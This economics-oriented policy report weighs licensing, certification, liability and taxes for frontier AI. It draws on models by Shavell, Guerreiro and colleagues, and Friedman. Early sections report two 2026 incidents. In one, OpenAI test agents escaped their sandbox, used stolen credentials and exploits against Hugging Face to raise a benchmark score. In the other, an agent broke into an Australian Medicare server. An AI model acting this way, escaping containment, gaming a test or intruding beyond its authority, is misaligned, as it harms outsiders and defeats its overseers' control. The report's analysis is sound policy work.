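# Licensing and certification of AI systems to make developers bear external costs: design options and enforcement

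## External costs of AI, and what licences and certificates are

Licensing and certification control an activity by requiring someone to examine it, either before it starts or as a condition of its continuing. Governments use them for medicines, aircraft, nuclear plants and surgeons. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed them for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The economic argument for them starts from the observation that a company building such a model does not pay for all the harm the model can do to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, so the company has less reason to prevent that harm than society does.

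An external cost is harm that an activity does to people who take no part in it and that the person causing it does not pay for. Suppose the owner of a bar underneath a block of flats earns an extra £300 a night by staying open from midnight to two, while the noise deprives the neighbours of sleep they value at £500 in total. She stays open because she earns the £300 and does not bear the £500 loss, which leaves the owner and neighbours together £200 worse off each night. Soundproofing would end the noise for £100 a night, but she has no reason to buy it. If she had to compensate the neighbours for lost sleep, staying open with the noise would lose her £200, closing at midnight would earn her nothing extra, and soundproofing would leave her £200 ahead, so she would soundproof the bar and stay open. Internalising an external cost means making the party who causes it bear it, as this rule does,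 so that the party's own calculation matches society's.

The rule works for the bar because everyone can tell where the noise comes from and can roughly estimate its cost. In two well-documented AI incidents of 2026, the victims did not at first know who had caused the harm, and nobody has yet estimated its cost.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out long series of actions on a computer with little human direction. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* relays OpenAI's account of the break-in. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one not yet released, were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model finds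 and exploits software flaws. They escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to extract information that would raise their score.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to a Reuters report cited by Mint, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted, and the two companies began to discuss the attack on or around 20 July. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face therefore ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 actions, as Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't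 suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

None of these reports gives a figure for Hugging Face's losses. The only large number in circulation, $100 million, is the value of the computing power that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide so that outside developers could build cyber defences. He also asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Delangue made these requests instead of suing, but by the end of September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over the hack that seeks a court order to prevent a repeat. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. It is still unclear whether the courts will make OpenAI bear any of the cost.

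Jacobs notes that some security researchers blame human error, possibly OpenAI's failure to isolate a test environment properly, rather than a new kind of attack. An outsider bore the cost of the clean-up either way, but the explanation matters for licence design because it affects whether an examiner should look at the model or at the laboratory around it.

The break-in at an Australian government portal seems to have done less damage and is better documented. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, uses the portal to publish Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from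 another health agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. For at least four weeks, OpenAI had a record of a break-in through a flaw that the agency running the server did not know about. OpenAI reported it by email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. Australian taxpayers paid for the agency's security analysts to work overnight validating the report, for penetration testers to help confirm the flaw, and for the taskforce and cross-agency review that the government later set up.

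OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the direct implications minor but insisting that the matter was serious. The federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. None of these accounts gives a cost for the staff time, the taskforce or the review.

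OpenAI is not responsible for all of the costs, either. The portal was already vulnerable, and Albanese wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The agency therefore got a warning about a real weakness, though late and in a way it had not chosen. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites against agents. That may well be sound advice, but the spending would be an external cost, since the organisations would be paying to guard against other people's agents, including malicious ones.

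OpenAI has borne some of the cost itself. In October it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or roughly $15 million a month, on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of this kind, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This money pays for finding incidents, not for reimbursing anyone. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. There is therefore solid evidence that outsiders bear costs, but almost none on how large those costs are. Neither incident came close to the harm that most worries supporters of licensing, which would leave a developer judgment-proof, meaning that its assets would be smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay.

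### What a firm may not do without each instrument

People use "licence", "certificate", "audit" and "registration" loosely, which causes a good deal of the disagreement about AI licensing. Asking what a firm may not do without each one distinguishes them fairly well.

| Instrument | What it is | What a firm may not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An entry for the firm or its system on an official list | Operate unlisted; no official judges whether the system is safe |
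| Audit | An examination of records, practices or systems against stated requirements | Where a law demands one, skip it; release need not wait for the result |
| Certification | A statement by an examiner that a system, firm or state meets a set standard | Claim to be certified; anything further depends on a law or a customer |
| Accreditation | Approval of the examiners themselves by a higher body | Nothing, if it is a developer; an examiner may not issue certificates that the scheme recognises |
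| Licence | Official permission without which an activity is illegal | Carry on the activity |

The certificate is the hardest of these terms to define, because its force depends on the law around it. In Great Britain, most cars more than three years old need an annual roadworthiness test, the MOT. The certificate issued by the garage only describes the condition of the brakes, lights and tyres on the day of the test. But the law bans driving the car on the road without one, so the certificate works as a licence. Without that ban, it would only be useful information for a buyer. The garage itself needs authorisation from a government agency to test cars, which this report calls accreditation.

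Some American states have already adopted instruments weaker than licences. Under New York's RAISE Act, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on they must publish their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage severe risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A firm that fails to register may face enforcement. But none of these duties requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model, so the Act creates a registration scheme with reporting duties rather than a licence. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. Such a requirement becomes a licence only if a developer that fails or misses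 an audit loses the right to continue operating.

Who issues a licence or certificate matters as much as what it permits. ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for the vocabulary of conformity assessment, classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the developer assesses its own product. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that tests a model before buying it. A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the product. The standard reserves "certification" for third-party statements and calls a developer's statement about itself a "declaration".

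Under these definitions, OpenAI's assurance about patient records was first-party. Services Australia's investigation fits none of the three categories, since the agency had neither built the agent nor bought it. The categories were developed for sellers and buyers, and they leave out bystanders who are harmed. A buyer's tests will not protect bystanders, because a buyer looks for faults that would harm the buyer. That leaves a third party, examining the system against a standard written with bystanders in mind, which is one reason AI licensing proposals rely so heavily on independent examiners.

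### How the idea entered AI policy

Licensing became a mainstream proposal for AI on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a new agency to grant and revoke licences for AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities, along with safety standards and independent audits. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Many critics suspected that Altman was asking for a barrier against OpenAI's competitors. He had told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects working at a smaller scale, which addresses the concern about smaller competitors but not about rivals of OpenAI's own size.

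In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly once released. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to secure compliance. For compliance, it considered a regulator with power to punish violations, as well as licences for deployment and possibly for development. It also warned about premature and excessive regulation. In September Richard Blumenthal, chair of the Senate subcommittee where Altman had testified, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, released a short framework for legislation. It would have required companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated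 general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Congress did not enact it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reporting for models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but did not require licences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Where the law stands

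As of late November 2026, the United States had no general licence requirement for training or releasing a frontier model. According to Tam, federal safeguards were largely voluntary, and bills to add mandatory ones had not passed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the state laws of California, New York and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal government can still stop a particular model by other means. For example, Anthropic attributed a June 2026 interruption of access to two of its models to export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

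The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the maker of a very large model to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but it does not require permission before release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closest to a licence. They require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could influence public opinion, and in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they open such a service to the public. The rules focus heavily on content, and they do not license training, because they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. Australia's government plans mandatory standards for every frontier company that wants to operate there, and intends to put them to parliament in 2027.

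## Why approve in advance instead of taxing or suing afterwards

A government can make AI developers bear external costs without licensing their systems. It can let victims sue for damages after a system has harmed them, or it can charge the developer a tax equal to the harm, known as a Pigouvian tax. Both give the developer a reason to reduce harm but leave it free to decide what to build and when to release it. A licence takes away part of that freedom, and a regulator who decides badly can block a useful product or let a dangerous one through. The case for approval in advance therefore depends on lawsuits and taxes working less well.

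### When lawsuits are enough

Much of the argument goes back to Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which compared safety regulation with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. He argued that the choice depends on whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

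*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his back garden and hits his neighbour's garage. Liability works well in this case because the man knows more about the tree than any official could, he can probably afford the repair, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Officials also don't have to inspect all the gardens where no accident happens. Liability works badly for nuclear accidents, which can cost more than the operator owns, and for asbestos, where a victim may fall ill decades later and be unable to prove the cause.

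Developers know their own models far better than governments do, and the models change faster than the rules, which seems to weaken the case for approval in advance. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, warns that a rule requiring audits only above a fixed model size could soon miss smaller models that had become just as dangerous. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well, even compared with earlier new technologies. But Shavell allows that a regulator may know more where judging a risk takes specialist expertise. For example, a government laboratory that studies pathogens probably knows better than an AI company which answers would help someone make a weapon.

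For the largest harms, approval in advance has an advantage because developers may be unable to pay for the damage afterwards. Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, as comparisons. He doubts that any AI firm could pay for a catastrophe of that size. No court could award damages after human extinction, the risk that worries some researchers most.

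Lawsuits also look unlikely for many AI harms. Shavell was concerned with harms that are hard to trace, slow to appear, or spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Services Australia learned of the June break-in only because OpenAI told it, almost twelve weeks later. A developer with poorer records, or one less willing to disclose the break-in, might never have faced a claim. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, but its chief executive still preferred not to sue.

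Liability costs less to administer than licensing, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a licensing office examines every applicant. This difference matters less for frontier AI than for activities with many applicants, because few companies train frontier models, though each examination could be expensive.

The case for approving AI systems in advance depends on the harm. A lawsuit is good enough when a delivery robot scrapes a parked car, because the owner can identify the operator and the operator can pay. If a model helps someone release a virus, the victims are unlikely to find out who was responsible, and whoever was responsible probably couldn't pay for the damage. The rest of the argument is mostly about harms of this second kind.

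### The firm that cannot pay

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its spending on safety to minimise the sum of that spending and the damages it expects to pay. If it causes harm H and owns assets A, a court can collect only the smaller of the two, min(H, A), and only if someone sues successfully, which happens with probability q. The firm therefore takes too little care when q × min(H, A) is less than H.

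Now take a single safety measure that costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by Δp. Society gains from the measure if

c < Δp × H

but the firm gains from it only if

c < q × Δp × min(H, A).

If a successful lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the firm will take the measures that society would want. Otherwise, it will refuse some of them.

Suppose that $1 billion of extra security and testing would cut the chance of a $500 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%, a fall of 0.8 percentage points. The expected harm falls by $4 billion, four times the cost of the measure. But a firm that has $50 billion of assets and is certain to be held liable expects to save only 0.8% of $50 billion, or $0.4 billion, so it will not spend the $1 billion. Raising the damages would change nothing, because the firm would already be bankrupt after paying $50 billion. It would need $125 billion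 of assets before the measure paid for itself, or $250 billion if it had only an even chance of being held liable. Only the assets left after the disaster count, and investors may well have fled by then, so a high share price beforehand gives little assurance that the firm could pay.

A licensing rule that requires the measure avoids this problem, because the firm must spend the $1 billion regardless of its assets. But the regulator now has to estimate Δp, the reduction in the chance of an accident. If the measure lowers that chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $0.5 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1 billion, so the rule wastes $0.5 billion. A firm that knew the true figure and faced the full cost of an accident would not have taken the measure.

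With these figures the measure breaks even at 0.2 points, so an estimate of 0.8 could be four times too high before the rule wasted money. A regulator torn between 0.8 and 0.1 should require the measure if it thinks the higher figure has more than a one-in-seven chance of being right. This tolerance of error comes entirely from the size of H, which is a reason to be a little wary of it. If the assumed disaster is large enough, almost any precaution looks worthwhile, and there are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much a given precaution helps. The calculation is more useful for showing that the firm's decision will be wrong than for deciding what the regulator should require instead.

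Competition makes the firm's decision worse. Friedman describes a race in which each developer fears losing the market to a rival if it spends time and computing power on safety, so each one skimps on safety even if all would prefer to slow down together. He cites Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he dragged his feet on AI until he concluded that it was happening with or without him.

In the example above, a firm with $250 billion of assets and certain liability would save $2 billion by adopting the $1 billion measure, so it would adopt it. Now suppose the measure also delays a release by two months, and $1.5 billion of profit goes to a rival as a result. The measure now costs the firm $2.5 billion, so the firm refuses. The measure is still worth having for society, which loses little of the $1.5 billion because the rival earns it. If the law requires both firms to adopt the measure, neither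 can gain by skipping it, but this only helps against rivals the law can reach.

### Using liability and a standard together

A country with licences may still have reason to allow lawsuits. In Shavell's model, firms differ in how much harm an accident would do. The regulator knows the range of harms but not where each firm falls within it, so it has to set one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability, each firm knows its own risk and adjusts its care to match, but it takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt.

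When firms face both a safety standard and liability for harm, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability. The standard makes the firms that would have taken the least care take more, and the fear of damages leads riskier firms to exceed it. Shavell illustrates this with firms whose accidents would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator uses a standard alone, the best one requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives his results for three combinations of firms' assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

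| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better of the two used alone | Best standard with both in force | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 | All |

In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make firms do more than the standard requires. Frontier AI seems to be at or below that row for catastrophes, since Shavell's poorest firms could still pay for 60% of the worst accident, while the AI firm in the earlier example could pay for only 10%. That firm could easily pay for a break-in at another company, though, so the threat of damages still gives it a reason to do more to prevent break-ins than the licence requires.

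Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that the firms do not. In his example, the firms expect a hidden part of the harm to be $10,000. If the regulator knows that it is $20,000, the best joint standard rises from $70 to $81, and if the regulator knows that it is zero, it is best to set no standard. An AI regulator could be in this position if it collected incident reports from every laboratory and each laboratory saw only its own.

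Lawsuits can fail to make a firm take enough care even when it is rich and certain to end up in court. Under negligence law, a firm pays only if the court decides that it took too little care. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, analyse what happens when the firm cannot predict how much care the court will require. Because the firm might escape payment, preventing an accident saves it less than it saves society, which encourages too little care. But extra care also improves its chances in court, which might encourage too much. When the uncertainty is very large, a little more care barely changes those chances, and in their model the firm then takes too little.

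Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering, then a new technology, as their example of an uncertain legal standard. AI testing would be an equally good example today. OpenAI could hardly have known in July 2026 how securely a court would expect it to isolate an agent that it was testing for hacking skill. Their reasoning differs from Shavell's, but Kolstad and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion, that a standard used alongside liability should be lower than one used alone.

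Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, are more worried about courts punishing careful firms by mistake. Unpredictable lawsuits discourage people from starting firms and developing products that society would want. Setting a safety standard in advance can therefore increase useful activity, and in some situations they would exempt firms that meet the standard from all liability, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. A safe harbour makes sense if court errors are the main problem, but it removes the incentive that, in Shavell's model, makes riskier firms do more than the minimum.

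### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes to strengthen liability without requiring developers to hold a licence. Under his scheme, shared residual liability, a frontier developer that causes a catastrophe pays what it can and the other frontier developers pay the rest. He borrows the idea from the American state associations that make surviving insurers cover the claims of a failed one. A formula would set each company's share by its riskiness, using inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue.

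Suppose that the $50 billion firm in the example has five rivals of the same size. After a $500 billion accident, victims could collect up to $300 billion from the six firms instead of $50 billion from one. The firm itself would still lose only $50 billion, so it would have no more reason than before to buy the safety measure. But the measure would now reduce the rivals' expected losses by 0.8% of $250 billion, or $2 billion. The firm would need only another $0.6 billion to make the measure worth buying, so the rivals could pay that amount and still come out $1.4 billion ahead on average.

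Friedman expects developers to work out arrangements of this kind themselves, such as agreements on safety practices and outside audits, or a mutual insurance fund that charges careful members less. Large American law firms already run such funds despite competing with one another. He would add an explicit exemption from competition law so that developers could make these agreements without fear of prosecution. A major advantage is that the companies, which know more than the regulator, estimate Δp instead of the regulator having to do so.

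A firm may take more risks if its rivals share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. He is not sure this is best, because bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or let less scrupulous buyers acquire the firm's technology. One alternative is to have rivals start paying above a fixed sum and treat their contributions as loans to the responsible firm.

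Another problem is that the formula sets a developer's share by computing power, parameters and revenue, which measure its size rather than its care, so buying the safety measure would not lower that share. Rivals would also have to know what happens inside one another's laboratories, which companies in a race try hard to conceal. An AI catastrophe might wipe out much of the value of every AI company just when they had to pay. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found the first company liable. It would raise more money for victims than ordinary liability does, but $300 billion is still a small part of $16 trillion. Compulsory insurance, discussed later with the examiners, has a similar limit.

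### Taxing developers who think their models are safe

A tax charged in advance avoids some of the problems with lawsuits, because no victim has to trace the harm to the firm and the firm pays while it still has money. But the government has to set the tax before anyone knows the damage, whereas a court can measure the damage after it happens. Shavell makes this distinction in a footnote on the economist Martin Weitzman, whose 1974 work asked whether a regulator should set a price, such as a pollution tax, or a quantity.

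In Weitzman's analysis, firms know their costs and the regulator does not. If the cost of each further bit of precaution hardly rises, a slightly wrong tax will cause firms to take far too much precaution or far too little. This mistake is serious if the benefit of each further bit changes sharply with the amount, and the regulator then does better to set the quantity directly. A tax does better in the opposite case. By this reasoning, a tax might suit a harm such as AI-written spam, which grows steadily with volume. A quantity rule might suit safeguards against engineered viruses, if a small weakness could let through a very large harm.

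*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) identifies a different weakness in taxes that does not depend on how steep these curves are. In the paper's model, the regulator can't see how dangerous the developer believes its own AI to be.

The model has one developer, many households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can release the AI widely or withdraw it. Some of the harm falls on users themselves, who will pay less if they expect it, so the developer has a reason to prevent it. The rest falls on everyone, whether or not they use the AI. The developer suffers this wider harm only as one household among many, so it mostly ignores it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make a similar distinction between a system that does what its operator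 wants and one that also serves the people it affects.

Suppose there are 1,000 households, and each user values the AI at $100 after allowing for any harm to himself. The regulator expects each additional user to cost every household 15 cents, or $150 in total. Society would lose $50 per user, so the AI should not go on general sale yet. The developer expects a cost of only 5 cents per household, or $50 per user. Without regulation, it charges each user $100 and sells to everyone.

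Suppose the government bills the developer afterwards for the actual harm. This would work if the developer and the regulator expected the same harm, but the developer expects to pay only $50 out of each $100, so it still releases the AI. If the regulator is right, the developer will pay $150 per user and regret the release, but by then the harm has happened. The developer would make this mistake even if it had no risk of insolvency.

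The government could instead charge the developer the regulator's estimate of $150 before release. The developer would then withdraw the AI, which is what the regulator wants. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best tax for the final decision is zero if the AI is worth releasing and the entire price if it is not. Nobody sells a product when the tax takes all the revenue, so a tax of the entire price amounts to a ban.

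The tax gives developers the wrong incentive at the testing stage. A trial on a few users might show that the harm is smaller than the regulator fears, and society would accept some harm in return for that knowledge. A larger trial is more likely to give an answer, but it exposes more people. An optimistic developer wants too large a trial, even after paying for the expected harm, because it is too confident that the result will allow a profitable release. A correct tax would have to charge extra for that confidence, but the regulator cannot observe how confident a developer is, and a developer who is asked will claim to be pessimistic to pay less. A single rate based on the average developer leads the most optimistic firms to test on too many people and the least optimistic to test on too few.

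Approval in advance avoids this problem. At the first stage, the regulator either permits full release or limits the trial to the number of users that is best for society. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants a trial at least that large and goes up to the limit, whatever its private beliefs. At the second stage, the regulator looks at the results and either permits wide release or orders withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this achieves the best possible outcome in their model, even when a developer cannot pay more than its sales revenue.

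The policy has been compared with the regulatory sandboxes that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2015, which let firms try new financial products on limited groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have copied the idea. Pilot schemes for self-driving cars similarly limit trials to particular areas.

The result does not rule out every tax. In a footnote, Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that confiscates the developer's revenue whenever it departs from the approved number of users, which works exactly as well as approval. Such a tax seems hard to distinguish from a licence with a very large fine. They also cite a later paper by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, in which taxes set in advance achieve the best outcome. His model lacks the hidden differences in belief that prevent this in theirs.

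### What the result assumes

The most questionable assumption is that the regulator's beliefs count as society's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a revised version of the paper, states openly that it judges welfare by those beliefs. If the optimistic developer in the example is right, each user does only $50 of harm and gets $100 of benefit, so society loses $50 for every user the regulator keeps out. Charging the developer for harm afterwards would then have worked better, since the developer would have released the AI and paid for the damage. The theorem shows that approval is the best way to act on the regulator's view, but not whether that view is right. Whether to act on it is again Shavell's question about knowledge.

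A regulator could overestimate or underestimate the dangers of AI. Guerreiro and colleagues cite two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to show how far experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun has called such concerns overblown. The case for trusting a regulator over a developer should therefore rest on the developer's financial incentive to believe its product is safe, not on the regulator being cleverer. But regulators have biases too, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that large firms may capture them and that heavy compliance costs could stifle innovation.

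The model also assumes that developers never worry more than the regulator does. A developer that did might test on fewer people than the limit allows, and the limit could not make it test on more. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues' revised paper presents this as a real example of the limited testing that their model predicts without regulation. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes limit access voluntarily. In the revised model, though, a developer that suffers none of the wider harm releases to everyone at once if customers will pay. Voluntary limits therefore depend on the developer bearing some of that harm, and even then they may not be as tight as would be best for society.

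Because the two-stage model has only one developer, it leaves out the race between developers and the problem this creates for the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li, who find that when firms know more than the regulator, competition makes it harder to get reliable information out of them, so the regulator approves fewer beneficial innovations. The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results, but a real developer racing for approval would have reasons to present them favorably.

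Finally, the second stage is useful only if a release can be reversed. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no weight. Nobody can then act on what a trial reveals, so the regulator has to approve or reject the release at the outset using what it already knows. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but not one it has published for anyone to download, and this also makes enforcement much harder.

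Even a reversible trial may not contain the harm. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a limit on outside users would not have stopped them. The two-stage policy would also have to cover the test environment, or regulators would make their first decision after the damage.

### Whether learning argues for delay

All of this assumes that a regulator can order a trial when it wants information. Economists disagree about whether a government that is still learning about AI should slow its spread or encourage it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model the adoption of a productive but risky technology across several sectors of the economy while society learns how dangerous it is. They find that adoption should be gradual, and typically slow at first and faster later. If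 the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps but does not fully solve the problem.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that such conclusions depend on how regulators learn. If harms show up only in real use, regulators learn nothing about them by delaying adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that faster adoption then brings the productivity benefits and exposes the harms sooner. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued much the same in an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn".

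The two models differ mainly in whether society learns about risks as time passes, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, or by using the technology, as in Gans's. Each is probably right about some AI risks. Researchers can test an AI system on dangerous chemistry before anyone buys it, but it is hard to see how they could measure its effect on elections without voters using it. Gans's case for speed is also stronger when society can reverse adoption, and weakest when even one instance of the harm would be unacceptable.

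Gans's practical advice is more cautious than the theory might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepts that AI is likely to have unintended consequences that are hard to undo. He recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. This is close to the first stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy, and the remaining disagreement is about who decides how small the experiment should be.

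The regulator also learns nothing from an experiment if the developer keeps the results to itself. The Medicare break-in was the sort of early warning that learning by doing is supposed to produce, but OpenAI took weeks to pass it on.

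## How a certificate rewards safety built into the system

Meeting a safety standard costs a developer money and mostly protects other people, so the developer needs a reason to do it. A certificate can provide one in three ways, which differ a good deal in strength. The law can keep uncertified systems off the market, courts can treat a certified developer more leniently after an accident, and buyers, including governments, can prefer certified products.

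### One firm under four rules

Take a firm that can sell its AI system with or without a certificate. Meeting the standard costs $200 million. Certified sales are worth $1,000 million, because some buyers pay more for a certified system, and the certified firm has no liability for harm. Uncertified sales are worth $900 million, but the firm expects to pay $50 million in damages. It will get the certificate only if

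cost of meeting the standard < extra sales + damages avoided.

Here the cost is $200 million and the two rewards add up to $150 million. The firm would earn $800 million with the certificate and $850 million without it, so it stays uncertified.

Now the legislature makes uncertified firms strictly liable, so they pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. Expected damages rise to $150 million. The firm would earn only $750 million without a certificate, so it gets one. A ban on uncertified sales has the same effect, since the firm would then earn nothing without a certificate.

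| Rule | Earnings if certified | Earnings if uncertified | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for anyone; buyers' trust is the only reward | $800m | $900m | Stays uncertified |
| Ordinary liability, with certified firms exempt | $800m | $850m | Stays uncertified |
| Strict liability, with certified firms exempt | $800m | $750m | Gets certified |
| Ban on uncertified sales | $800m | $0 | Gets certified |

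Strict liability changes the decision only if the firm could actually pay the damages, while a ban also works on a judgment-proof firm.

The firm's earnings leave out most of the harm. Suppose the uncertified system does $250 million of expected harm to outsiders. Even under strict liability, the firm would pay only $150 million, because some victims never learn who harmed them and the worst accidents would bankrupt the firm. The certified system does $80 million of expected harm. If sales equal the system's value to buyers, society gains $650 million from the uncertified system (900 − 250) and $720 million from the certified one (1,000 − 200 − 80). Strict liability and the ban both lead the firm to choose the certified system.

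The firm would make the same choice even if the standard were useless. If the certified system still did $250 million of harm, society would gain only $550 million from it, but the firm would earn $800 million by certifying, because it pays for none of the harm. A certificate that removes all liability rewards the firm for passing an examination, whether or not passing makes anybody safer.

### What buyers will pay for

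Buyers usually can't see how safe an AI system is. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes qualities that outsiders can detect only by observing a system many times, such as bias, from those they can't detect at all, such as how thoroughly the developer tested it. A certificate can inform buyers about both, which lets a careful developer charge more than a careless one. The extra $100 million of sales in the example comes from this advantage.

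But buyers mostly pay for their own safety, just as they test for faults that would harm them. A hospital gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using its diagnostic model to design a virus. Likewise, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment, and OpenAI's customers had little to gain from isolating that environment better. A certificate covering such safeguards would benefit society but might add little to sales.

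Safety can be hard to sell even when it protects the buyer. Arbel (2026) recalls in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. But Volvo, which introduced the three-point belt in 1959, went on to build one of the world's best-known car brands on its reputation for safety. Unlike a seat belt, a bonnet designed to injure pedestrians less severely doesn't protect the person who buys it, so I expect few drivers would pay extra for one.

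There is some evidence to the contrary from ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment. Much of the benefit of less pollution goes to strangers, yet studies that Cihon and colleagues cite found that certified companies were more likely to have proper environmental practices, and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. Some customers evidently care about harm to others, or at least want suppliers who can show that they care. These findings are correlations, however, and cleaner companies may have been more likely to apply.

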